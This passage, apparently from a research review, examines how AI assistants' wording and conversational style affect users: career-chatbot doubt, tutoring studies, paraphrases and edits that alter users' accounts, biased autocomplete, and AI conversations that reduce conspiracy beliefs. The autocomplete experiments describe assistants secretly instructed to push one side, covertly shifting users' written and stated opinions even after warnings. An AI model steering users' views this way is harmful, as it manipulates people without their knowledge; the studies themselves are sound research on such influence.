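People whom the chatbot had asked to decide more often reported more doubt by the end of the programme. The coefficient was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36) after adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender, and it stayed similar after also adjusting for how much people had written and how long they had spent. The share of the chatbot's turns that contained praise ranged from 24% to 73% across people, but it predicted no outcome. People who were more doubtful at the start had received more praise, and once the analysis accounted for this, praise was no longer linked to doubt at the end. Everyone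 received some praise, so the trial can't show what effect a chatbot that never praised would have had. Experiments on assistants that agree with users' views, covered in a later section, test a different behaviour.

The link between requests and doubt is only a correlation. The chatbot made more requests when people hesitated, and adjusting for initial doubt can miss some of that hesitation. Suppose two people start with the same doubt score, but one has a worry about nursing that the questionnaire misses. That person hesitates when the chatbot asks for a goal, so the chatbot asks again. They might have ended the week just as doubtful if it had asked only once.

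There are other reasons for caution. The link was the only one of 32 to remain statistically significant after a correction for running many tests, and it came from 107 people. It fell to 0.13 when the analysis left out the day with the most requests. In the first run it was 0.10, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the number of requests did not predict anything a month later. The link in the second run is also much larger than the 0.04 difference in doubt between the chatbot and survey groups. If repeated requests caused that much doubt, the chatbot group should probably have ended up further from the survey group. The mismatch makes more sense if much of the link comes from indecisive people, who received more requests and would have been doubtful anyway.

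### Other explanations for the doubt

Soh and colleagues suggested that people who write on their own feel more ownership of their conclusions. This could be true however the chatbot behaves, because just having to answer to someone, even a machine, may make a plan feel less like one's own. Nepal and colleagues could not test this by counting the chatbot's moves, because those counts only allow comparisons among chatbot users, all of whom had to answer to the chatbot.

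A conversation might also keep people considering options for longer than a survey would. The chatbot group's greater flexibility and its broader exploration a month later both fit this explanation.

The extra doubt could be an improvement. Someone might start the week certain that they want to be a lawyer, then realise while describing what attracts them to law that they mainly enjoy arguing with friends. They should be less certain afterwards. The trial would record this as a loss of commitment, because its questionnaires measured how settled people felt, not how good their plans were.

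Other results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. The chatbot almost never raised a problem with a plan, so people would have had to think of nearly all the objections themselves. The chatbot group also reported exploring their choices in less depth than the survey group did. People who received more requests to decide were not considering more careers at the end, contrary to what Nepal and colleagues had predicted. About two thirds of the people who commented on whether the chatbot programme had changed their view of themselves said that it had not. Some people probably had good reasons for their new doubts, but on average the group seems to have become less settled without examining its plans more closely.

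An experiment could separate some of these explanations by randomly assigning people to the survey, a chatbot that asks for each decision once, or a chatbot that keeps asking. If only the persistent chatbot increased doubt, pressure to decide would be the likely cause. If both chatbots did, something about answering a chatbot would be a better explanation. Career advisers could then judge whether the doubts were justified by reading people's reasons without knowing which group each person was in.

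### A coach for shorter goals

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a similar comparison among employed adults in Britain and the United States. Everyone set three career goals for the coming month. Some people typed them in without help, others first answered written questions about their work and priorities, and the rest discussed the same topics with Leon, an AI coach built on a Claude model. The written questions took at least 20 minutes, and conversations with Leon averaged 22.

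Two weeks later, people rated their progress on a scale of one to seven. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no help. Leon did better than no help by 0.33 standard deviations, but its advantage over the written questions was only 0.08 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The analysis included 323 of the 517 people assigned to groups, which may have been too few to detect a modest difference between Leon and the written questions.

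The conversation did make the goals themselves more specific. A language model rated how specific each goal was, from zero to four, without being given the group it came from. Goals set with Leon averaged 2.04, compared with 0.85 for those set after the written questions and 0.75 for the rest. For example, "give a ten-minute talk at the next team meeting" is more specific than "get better at presentations". Making a goal specific is useful because it forces people to decide what they mean by it, but it doesn't show them whether the goal is worth having.

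People also felt more accountable to Leon for their progress than to the written questions, by 0.43 standard deviations. The paper's title credits this feeling with improving progress, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Schimpf and colleagues estimated that accountability explained the difference in progress between Leon and the written questions, but that difference was close to zero. They also measured accountability without randomly assigning it, so people who were already more motivated may have felt more accountable too.

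The career chatbot left people less committed, but with Leon, commitment to the goals did not differ reliably between the groups. Both findings can be right, because a goal for the next month is much easier to settle on than a career, and people spoke to Leon in a single session. In both trials, though, a fixed set of written questions gave people either most of the benefit of the conversation or slightly more.

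A smaller study suggests the two formats might help with different things. Wen and Ma (2026), in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, tested 111 Chinese university students. AI guidance improved the students' sense of agency and how clear they were about their values, while written prompts improved wise reasoning, which usually means considering other perspectives and the limits of one's own knowledge. This is a conference poster, so it is weak evidence until a larger study finds the same pattern.

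### Feeling that one understands

Researchers can't easily check whether someone's values really are clearer, but when people use an assistant to learn something, researchers can compare how well people think they understand it with how well they actually do. An assistant that explains a scientific concept can also supply facts the user has never come across, whereas the career chatbot had only what people told it about their lives.

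In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 students and recent graduates two tasks. In one, participants spent six to eight minutes using a chatbot to learn about an academic concept. In the other, they had 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their own understanding and wrote an answer, which a researcher marked.

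Each person used one of four chatbots, all running on the same older Meta model. The ordinary version gave a full answer straight away. The other three were modes of Deep3, a system the researchers had built. The explain-back mode gave an answer, asked people to explain it in their own words and then corrected their explanations. The hint mode held back the solution and helped people find the next step. The contrast mode showed counterarguments and plausible wrong answers.

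People who used the ordinary chatbot had high opinions of their understanding and the lowest marks on both tasks. On the concept task, the contrast with the explain-back group was clear in the averages:

| Chatbot | People's rating of their own understanding (1 to 5) | Mark (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65 | 1.90 |
| Explain-back | 4.32 | 2.36 |

With both columns rescaled from 0 to 100, the ordinary group rated its understanding at 91 and scored 63, while the explain-back group rated its understanding at 83 and scored 79. Ratings and scores do not measure exactly the same thing, so the ordinary group's 28-point gap is not an exact measure of overconfidence. The comparison between groups is more informative. On average, the explain-back group rated its understanding 8 points lower than the ordinary group did but scored 16 points higher.

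An example may help explain why this happens. Suppose you have eight coins, one of which is heavier, and you can use a balance scale twice to find it. An assistant explains that you should weigh three coins against three. If they balance, the heavy coin is one of the two left over, and you find it by weighing those two against each other. If one side sinks, you weigh two of its three coins against each other. If one of them sinks, it's the heavy coin, and if they balance, the heavy coin is the third.

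Each step follows from the one before, so it is easy to finish reading with the feeling of having solved the puzzle. But someone who has only followed the explanation may not know whether two weighings would be enough for nine coins, or for ten. Someone who has understood the method knows that each weighing has three possible outcomes (left side down, right side down, or balanced), so two weighings can distinguish at most nine possibilities, which is enough for nine coins but not ten. Asking someone to explain the method back can reveal this gap in understanding, just as asking them to write out how a zip works can. One participant using the explain-back mode said they had scrolled up to check the chatbot's answer before explaining it.

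The strongest result came from the coin task, where the ordinary group averaged only 1.40 out of four. The hint group scored 1.14 standard deviations higher, a large difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The explain-back group scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the ordinary group on both tasks. With roughly 21 people in each group, these differences fell just short of significance after the correction, so the result is promising but uncertain. People in this group gave only about one explanation per task on average, and some did not realise that the request was meant for them.

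Shorter answers or the chance to take a quiz might account for some of the Deep3 users' higher marks. The ordinary chatbot gave one long answer, which one user complained had too many details, while Deep3's replies were usually only a paragraph or two. Only Deep3 users could ask for summaries and quizzes. Eleftheriou and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so the experiment does not show that the ordinary chatbot was worse than using a textbook or thinking about the coins unaided.

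### An hour with an AI tutor

A much larger study found that AI tutoring can improve people's scores on questions they answer without help. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 people on the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use for admissions. Participants took a 27-question maths or verbal test, reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, and then spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor, or watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second test with different questions.

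AI tutoring improved scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), or about one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Scores with AI tutors were 0.6 points lower than with human tutors (90% interval from 2.2 points lower to 1.0 point higher). Northcutt and colleagues had defined any difference smaller than 4.1 points as equivalent. That margin is generous, since the whole benefit of AI tutoring over the videos was about six points, but the interval was well inside it.

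The human tutors had all either written GRE questions or taught the exam for at least five years. There were only nine for each subject, and they taught 140 of the sessions in the analysis, while the AI tutors taught 2,139. When the subjects were analysed separately, the maths results were close enough to count as equivalent, but the verbal results were too uncertain to show whether they were.

This result may seem to conflict with the poor marks of the ordinary chatbot's users, but the two studies tested quite different things:

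| | Deep3 experiment | StudentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One concept and one puzzle, at most 15 minutes each | Exam skills in maths or verbal reasoning, one hour |
| AI | An ordinary chatbot that gave a full answer | Thirteen AI tutors for each subject, with instructions to teach |
| Comparison | Chatbots that asked people to do more of the work | Human tutors or unrelated videos |
| Measure | A written answer, marked after the task | Change in score on new questions |

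The studies differ most in their assistants. The AI tutors in StudentBench saw every answer the student had given on the first test, planned a lesson around the mistakes and set practice problems. They were told to teach the method, not just give answers, which makes them more like Deep3's hint mode than its ordinary chatbot. The studies also used different comparison groups, so their results can differ without conflicting. An ordinary chatbot can teach people less than a hint-giving one but still more than an unrelated video.

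It also matters whether people are tested with or without the assistant, because they can do well with its help and badly afterwards. Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in high school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and others, where unrestricted AI help improved students' practice but lowered their later scores without it. They also cite a 2026 study by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, where people scored better on a knowledge test after studying and writing with AI. StudentBench used unaided tests, so its gains can't come from copying a tutor's answers. But people took the second test immediately after the session, so the gains may have faded later.

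StudentBench is less informative about which parts of the conversation helped. The AI tutors taught very differently. Claude Opus 4.8, at its higher reasoning setting, asked students to explain their reasoning at least once in 98% of its sessions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 47%. Yet the analysis found no reliable differences in learning between the 12 AI tutors it compared across both subjects. Simple text-matching rules identified the requests for explanations, and a session with one request counted the same as a session with twenty, so the comparison could easily miss a benefit from good questions.

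Northcutt and colleagues also gave some of the tutors more detailed instructions, which told them to let students attempt a problem before offering hints and to ask students for explanations. In an early pilot with 326 maths sessions, the average gain was 8.9 points with the detailed instructions and 14.3 with the brief ones. In later tests of two newer models, gains were about four points larger with the detailed instructions. None of these differences was reliable after adjustment. These results and the comparison between tutors give little support so far to the idea that asking students for more explanations raises exam scores, even though holding back the answer seemed to help people with the coin puzzle.

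Practice might account for much of the benefit. In the maths sessions, students who answered ten more practice problems correctly on the first attempt gained about 5.6 points more, after adjusting for their starting scores. This is another correlation that may not be causal, since students who learn quickly may both solve more problems and gain more. StudentBench had no group that did practice problems without a tutor, so it can't show how much of the six-point gain came from talking to the AI and how much from an hour of practice.

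## How the assistant's wording alters the user's account and views

An assistant usually restates its understanding of what users have said before it answers or advises them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) examined six models' replies to Reddit posts by people who wanted support. Every model paraphrased the post in at least 95% of its replies. The three models in the first of the paper's two studies asked the person a question in at most 11% of their replies, so most replies gave people a version of their own story without inviting them to correct it.

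Gueorguieva and colleagues define paraphrasing as restating something a person said to show understanding. They count it separately from validation, which reassures people that their feelings are normal, and from reappraisal, which helps people change a belief. These can be hard to tell apart in practice. They give "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" as an example of a paraphrase, but it adds an interpretation if the person only listed what they had to do that week.

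### Five ways a restatement can change an account

Suppose a user writes, "I'm probably not going to my sister's wedding. It's in Portugal, the flights are expensive, and we haven't talked much since the spring." An assistant could change this account in at least five ways:

| Change | Restatement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a hedge | "You're not going to your sister's wedding." | Turns a likely decision into a final one |
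| Adding a cause | "You haven't talked much since you fell out in the spring." | Adds a quarrel |
| Changing the emphasis | "You haven't talked much with your sister since the spring. Her wedding is in Portugal, the flights are expensive, and you're probably not going." | Keeps every fact but puts the relationship before the cost |
| Naming a feeling | "You're feeling hurt about your sister." | Adds an emotion the user may or may not have |
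| Narrowing the options | "So you can pay for the flights or miss the wedding." | Leaves out asking relatives to help with the fare, or ringing the sister first |

Some of these changes are much easier to catch than others. The user knows whether there was a quarrel and can say so. The version with the changed emphasis contains nothing false, so the user has nothing obvious to correct, but it makes a conversation about the relationship more likely than one about money. A missing "probably" is also easy to overlook, even though it was the only sign that the user had not fully decided.

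As with the complaint about dull tasks, the meaning the assistant added could still be right. The user might really be hurt, and might have mentioned the flights because money was easier to talk about.

### What changes when a model edits a text

Only the user knows what they meant, so it is hard to measure how faithfully an assistant restates it in a chat. Edited essays are easier to study because researchers can compare the edit with the original. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their own draft after getting feedback from an expert. Abdulhai's team gave the same drafts and feedback to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and asked for five kinds of revision, from correcting grammar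 to expanding the whole essay.

One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When Claude Haiku edited the passage for grammar, it kept the conclusion that America was not ready but removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edited sentence sounds more certain than the student's, and its reason now counts against its conclusion.

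Abdulhai and colleagues compared revisions across all the essays using software that represents each text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. These distances can also reflect changes in style, so they don't prove that the arguments changed.

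Minimal edits by the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns often means less first-person writing, and the models' versions tended to lose personal examples and asides. One student joked that driverless cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*, but Gemini's expanded version of the essay mentioned only futuristic fiction.

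The study gives no figure for how often the models reversed or strengthened a conclusion. It illustrates such changes with selected examples, and the reversed comparison may be an unusually bad example. The experts' feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to correct only the grammar also received conflicting requests for new content. This could explain some of the additions, though not the reversal.

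An older study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, which required leaving out most of the text. Another model then labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in about 22% of cases.

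Alessa and colleagues call this a change of framing, but their measure covers only tone. A summary that kept the same tone but blamed a different person for a problem would count as unchanged. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, and the most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. Reversals between positive and negative made up at most 4% of any model's summaries of reviews and less than 1% of its summaries of interviews. About 6% of the summaries matched the first third of the source clearly better than the middle third. If chat assistants did this, they would sometimes give too little weight to a point that the user was slow to reach. The models in the study included GPT-3.5 and Phi-3, which are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

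### Essays that no longer take a side

Abdulhai's team also ran an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and allowed the other 55 to use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, for example to look things up or get comments on their writing, and the other 27 had it write much of the essay.

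A language model then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people without AI. If 40% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The light users' essays resembled those written without AI.

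The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the model may not be what replaced people's opinions with a balanced discussion. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The researchers also didn't measure people's opinions beforehand, so we can't tell how many of the neutral essays misrepresented their authors. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result.

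To see whether experts are more careful, Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated, although the conference banned the use of AI to write reviews. The human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. The AI reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. Abdulhai and colleagues' abstract gives the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3. A reviewer who submits AI-generated text may be judging the paper by criteria they would not have chosen. But the reviews don't show what the reviewers thought, or how much of their own opinion they had given the model.

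### Seeing one's thoughts in someone else's words

People sometimes welcome a changed version of what they wrote. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces harsh or hopeless interpretations with more constructive ones. The participants read the new version, rated it, and discussed what they would keep, delete or change.

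Many participants described the AI as a mirror or felt that it was continuing their own thoughts. One woman wrote about a past relationship, and the AI's rewrite used the word "beneficial". She said that she had never thought of the relationship that way and that the word helped her reflect. Another participant struggled to name feelings that had become mixed together, and the rewrite separated them. A third said that writing normally meant feeling something and working out how to phrase it at the same time, so reading a reorganised version freed them to think about the experience itself.

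The ratings show a cost as well:

| Rating | Average change after reading the AI version | People who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of emotion (1 to 10) | −1.39 | 21 of 28 |
| Fits the person I want to be (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |
| Fits who I am now (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| Feels like my own text (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |

The study had no control group, and people gave their first ratings right after writing about something stressful, so their emotions might have calmed down without the rewrite. The fall in their sense of ownership is easier to explain, because they were comparing their own text with one a model had written for them.

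In the interviews, one woman who had described her worry in detail right up to the last moment said the rewrite compressed it into a story with a happy ending and "smoothed over all the jagged parts". Another rewrite had a man whose visa prevented him from visiting his family saying that he could find ways to stay connected, which he called empty talk.

One participant had both reactions. They were struck by the word "often" in the rewrite, which made their account more accurate because a plain "I don't" would have been too absolute. But they objected when the rewrite had them "commit" to embracing their identity, because they didn't feel confident enough to say that. They said they would be open to suggestions from another voice, as long as it did not pretend to be them.

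The word "beneficial" may have expressed something the woman already half knew about the relationship, in which case the AI helped her articulate it. Or it may have given her a new judgement, which felt like her own because it appeared in a text that began with "I". Yang and colleagues can't tell which happened, because they did not ask people, before showing them the rewrite, what their first draft had failed to express. Her feeling that the word fitted is some evidence for the first interpretation, but a plausible substitute for what she meant could produce the same feeling.

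The AI had instructions to change people's interpretations, so this study can't show how they would react to a restatement meant to be faithful. It does show that people can notice when their interpretation has been changed, under favourable conditions. They knew an AI had rewritten the text, they had just finished the original, and a researcher asked them to go through the new version in detail. Few of these conditions hold in an ordinary chat, where a user waiting for advice may only skim the restatement.

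### Opinions suggested in mid-sentence

People seem less likely to notice an assistant's influence when the assistant supplies text a few words at a time. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" for a change of attitude caused by the wording a system suggests while someone writes, without any open argument.

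Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model. When a person stopped typing for about a second and a half, grey text appeared that continued their sentence, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. The people with the assistant were split into two groups. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

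People who wrote with an assistant favourable to social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people with no assistant, and those with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Part of this effect came from people accepting suggestions to save time, since those who finished fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's side. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

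Participants' opinions also shifted, though less than their posts did. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, while the posts shifted by about 0.5. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a post written with an assistant can exaggerate how much the writer's views have changed.

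Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made people stick to it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. Afterwards, the researchers asked people what they had thought before writing, and the answers also differed slightly between groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. People may have misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to what they had just written. If so, some would have underestimated how much they had changed.

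Few participants thought anything was wrong with the suggestions. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them said it was unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant argued against their view.

### Later experiments and the effect of warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the first compared the writing assistant with a plain list of the same arguments. Participants wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help, another got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone.

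People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, so information doesn't seem to explain the whole shift.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. They were not a random sample, but their self-selection makes the result more convincing. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none were probably less favourable to standardised tests to begin with. That should have made a shift towards the assistant's side harder to detect.

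The second experiment corrected the main weakness of the 2023 study by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. It covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. People's opinions moved in the direction of the suggestions, while the control group's didn't change.

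Warning some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight after they had finished writing.

It isn't clear why writing with the assistant changes opinions. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, they may infer what they think from reading their own text, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. The last explanation would fit the people whose opinions shifted even though they accepted none of the suggested words, because they had still read the suggestions. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term changes.

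### How suggestions decide what people write about

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. They replayed the whole session on screen so that participants could explain what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

People usually began writing about social media with their own ideas, such as how they had made friends online during the pandemic. When they paused to think, the assistant suggested a sentence and they started reading it. They then considered whether they agreed with that sentence instead of what they thought about social media, and agreeing was easier than thinking of something new. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but wrote about fake news, mental health and harassment after the assistant suggested them, reasoning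 that the suggestions "weren't wrong".

This influence is hard to notice because every one of those problems is real. Someone can reject each false statement an assistant makes and still end up with a one-sided essay, because nobody suggested points for the other side. The writers felt in control because they could delete anything, even though they couldn't choose which ideas appeared.

Writers who edited the assistant's suggestions often kept the underlying idea. One removed "overall" from a suggested sentence that called social media good for society, because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. The sentence became more cautious but was still about whether social media is good. Another writer disliked the assistant's positive tone and wrote a rebuttal, which was still about the topic the assistant had chosen.

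To check this on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their analysis helps explain the earlier result but can't independently confirm it. They sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction and global connections. The odds that a person wrote about a topic were 3.97 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion about it. When the analysis counted only words people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

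Odds ratios can sound larger than the effects they describe. Suppose a topic appeared in 20% of the essays by people who had seen no suggestion about it. Among people who had seen one, it would appear in about 50% of essays under the first odds ratio and about 29% under the second.

Part of this link probably runs in the opposite direction, because the assistant continued whatever people had already written. Someone who began writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because people received the favourable or the critical assistant at random. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and making connections around the world.

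Reading suggestions also took time. On average, about 31% of people's text came from suggestions they accepted, but they finished only about 7% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. Bhat's team estimated that people writing without an assistant paused long enough to have seen suggestions for only 72 seconds, so people with an assistant probably spent at least 37 seconds evaluating its suggestions. They could otherwise have used some of that time to think of their own points.

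### Would a plain restatement change anyone's mind?

These co-writing experiments used deliberately biased assistants that made suggestions in the middle of people's sentences. None of the experiments tested whether restating what a user said in a chat, without suggesting an opinion, affects what the user thinks later.

There are reasons to expect a faithful restatement to have a smaller effect. It contains no new arguments, and users read it after finishing their message, so it can't interrupt them while they are deciding what to say. In the experiment on standardised tests, reading a list of arguments changed opinions less than writing with the assistant did, and reading a restatement is more like reading the list.

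But a restatement has some advantages over a suggested argument. It is presented as what the user already thinks, so the user has less reason to guard against persuasion. People also generally prefer to accept restatements of what they have said. And a chat assistant may restate the same view many times in one conversation, whereas the participants in these experiments wrote a single short essay. Someone who reads "you're not going to your sister's wedding" in five replies might come to treat the decision as final, even though none of the replies gave a reason to stay home.

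Comparing a plain restatement with an altered one would show what the alteration adds, but not whether restating has an effect of its own. Researchers would need a third group to test that, with an assistant that asked the same questions but only acknowledged the answers. If people who got plain restatements became more certain than this group did, even an accurate restatement could strengthen a view. The researchers should also ask people at the end what they had thought at the beginning and compare the answers with what they wrote at the time, since people who misremember their original views won't notice that their views have changed.

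## Changing beliefs with facts and arguments

An assistant can also argue openly against what a user believes. Researchers have studied this most closely with conspiracy theories, because people often hold them firmly and an AI can usually find plenty of evidence against them. In the experiments, people explain a belief, the AI restates it, and the two then discuss it. These are most of the steps in an explanation-style dialogue.

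### How the conspiracy experiments work

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand introduced the procedure in the journal *Science* in 2024. Earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories usually had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers. The AI conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and it was still lower two months later.

Suppose someone thinks the US government faked the moon landings. The procedure has six steps:

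1. They describe the theory and explain why they find it convincing.
2. They add their evidence, such as a photograph in which the flag seems to wave although the moon has no air.
3. A language model restates the belief in one sentence, such as "The US government faked the Apollo moon landings."
4. They rate their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and say whether it summarises their view accurately.
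5. They discuss the theory with the AI, which might explain that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.
6. They rate the same sentence again.

The 2024 experiments left it unclear why people changed their beliefs. The evidence may have persuaded them, but so may the friendly tone of the conversation or the researchers' description of the program as neutral.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

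In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The first compared the standard conversation with seven variants, all using GPT-4:

| Version | Difference from the standard conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI's instructions were to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
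| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Debate | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| General summary | The rated sentence left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | People rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

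Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard conversation. In that version, the AI still told people the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

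Even the fall of 3.8 points may overstate what the AI achieved without facts. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in a group that discussed an unrelated topic. The first experiment had no such group, but if its participants' belief would also have fallen by 1.4 points after an unrelated discussion, only about 2.4 points came from the AI's stories and appeals.

Friendliness seems to have mattered little. When the AI didn't use facts, it was about as warm as in the standard conversation but changed people's minds much less. When it was instructed to inform people, it did far less to build rapport, but belief still fell as much as usual.

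When the researchers removed "facts", they also stopped the AI from using reasoned argument. In another version, it could point out that faking the moon landings would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years, which is mostly an inference about how people behave. The experiment can't show whether specific facts or this kind of reasoning would have worked on its own.

The other variants may also have had effects that the experiment missed. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, more than half the effect of the standard conversation. If presenting the conversation as a debate had reduced its effect by three points, the experiment would probably not have detected it. The estimated effect was 1.8 points smaller than usual for people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds, but the plausible range ran from 6.1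 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. The AI did not need to seem neutral, friendly or long-winded to have a large effect, but any of these features could still have helped a little.

### Could the restatement explain the result?

People rated the AI's one-sentence summary instead of their own description, so a poor summary could have distorted the result. Few people said the summary was inaccurate. In the first experiment, 5.6% of those who followed the usual procedure did. In the second, 88 people did, about 9% of those who had met the other entry requirements, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

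Asking people yes or no whether a summary matches their belief is a weak check, because people tend to accept restatements of what they have said. Someone who suspects that NASA staged some of the photographs might accept "The US government faked the Apollo moon landings" as a summary. If their rating then dropped from 70 to 50, it would be hard to say how much their suspicion about the photographs had changed. But a loose summary can't easily cause a drop by itself, because people rated the same sentence both times.

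Belief fell no less when the AI left people's own evidence out of the sentence, so the sentence's wording doesn't explain the fall either. In another variant, people gave their first rating before their evidence. Giving evidence first, as in the standard version, might already have made people doubt the theory or feel surer of it. Those who rated first started at 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Listing evidence therefore seems to have done little to reduce belief. This fits the policy experiments, where people who listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate.

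### What a conversation adds to a single message

In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and tested whether changing people's beliefs required a conversation. Some participants explained their belief and then received a single message from the AI, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 among those who had the full conversation. After subtracting the small change in the control group, Costello and colleagues estimated that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%).

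The later turns may therefore have added a fifth of the effect, though their share could be anywhere from nothing to two fifths. However, the conversation persuaded more people to switch sides than the message did. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% finished below it after a conversation, compared with 17% after a message.

But the AI wrote each single message in response to that person's explanation, unlike a leaflet that gives everyone the same arguments. The comparison shows that much of the effect can come from one good reply, but not how well the AI would have done without the explanation. For example, if someone doubts the moon landing because of the flag but never mentions it, the AI may write about moon rocks instead.

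In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) seem to find a larger advantage for conversation. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues and 19 models. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model did, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%.

These figures are closer to those from *Just the Facts* than they look, because they use the message as the starting point. Turning them around gives the share of the conversation's effect that the message kept:

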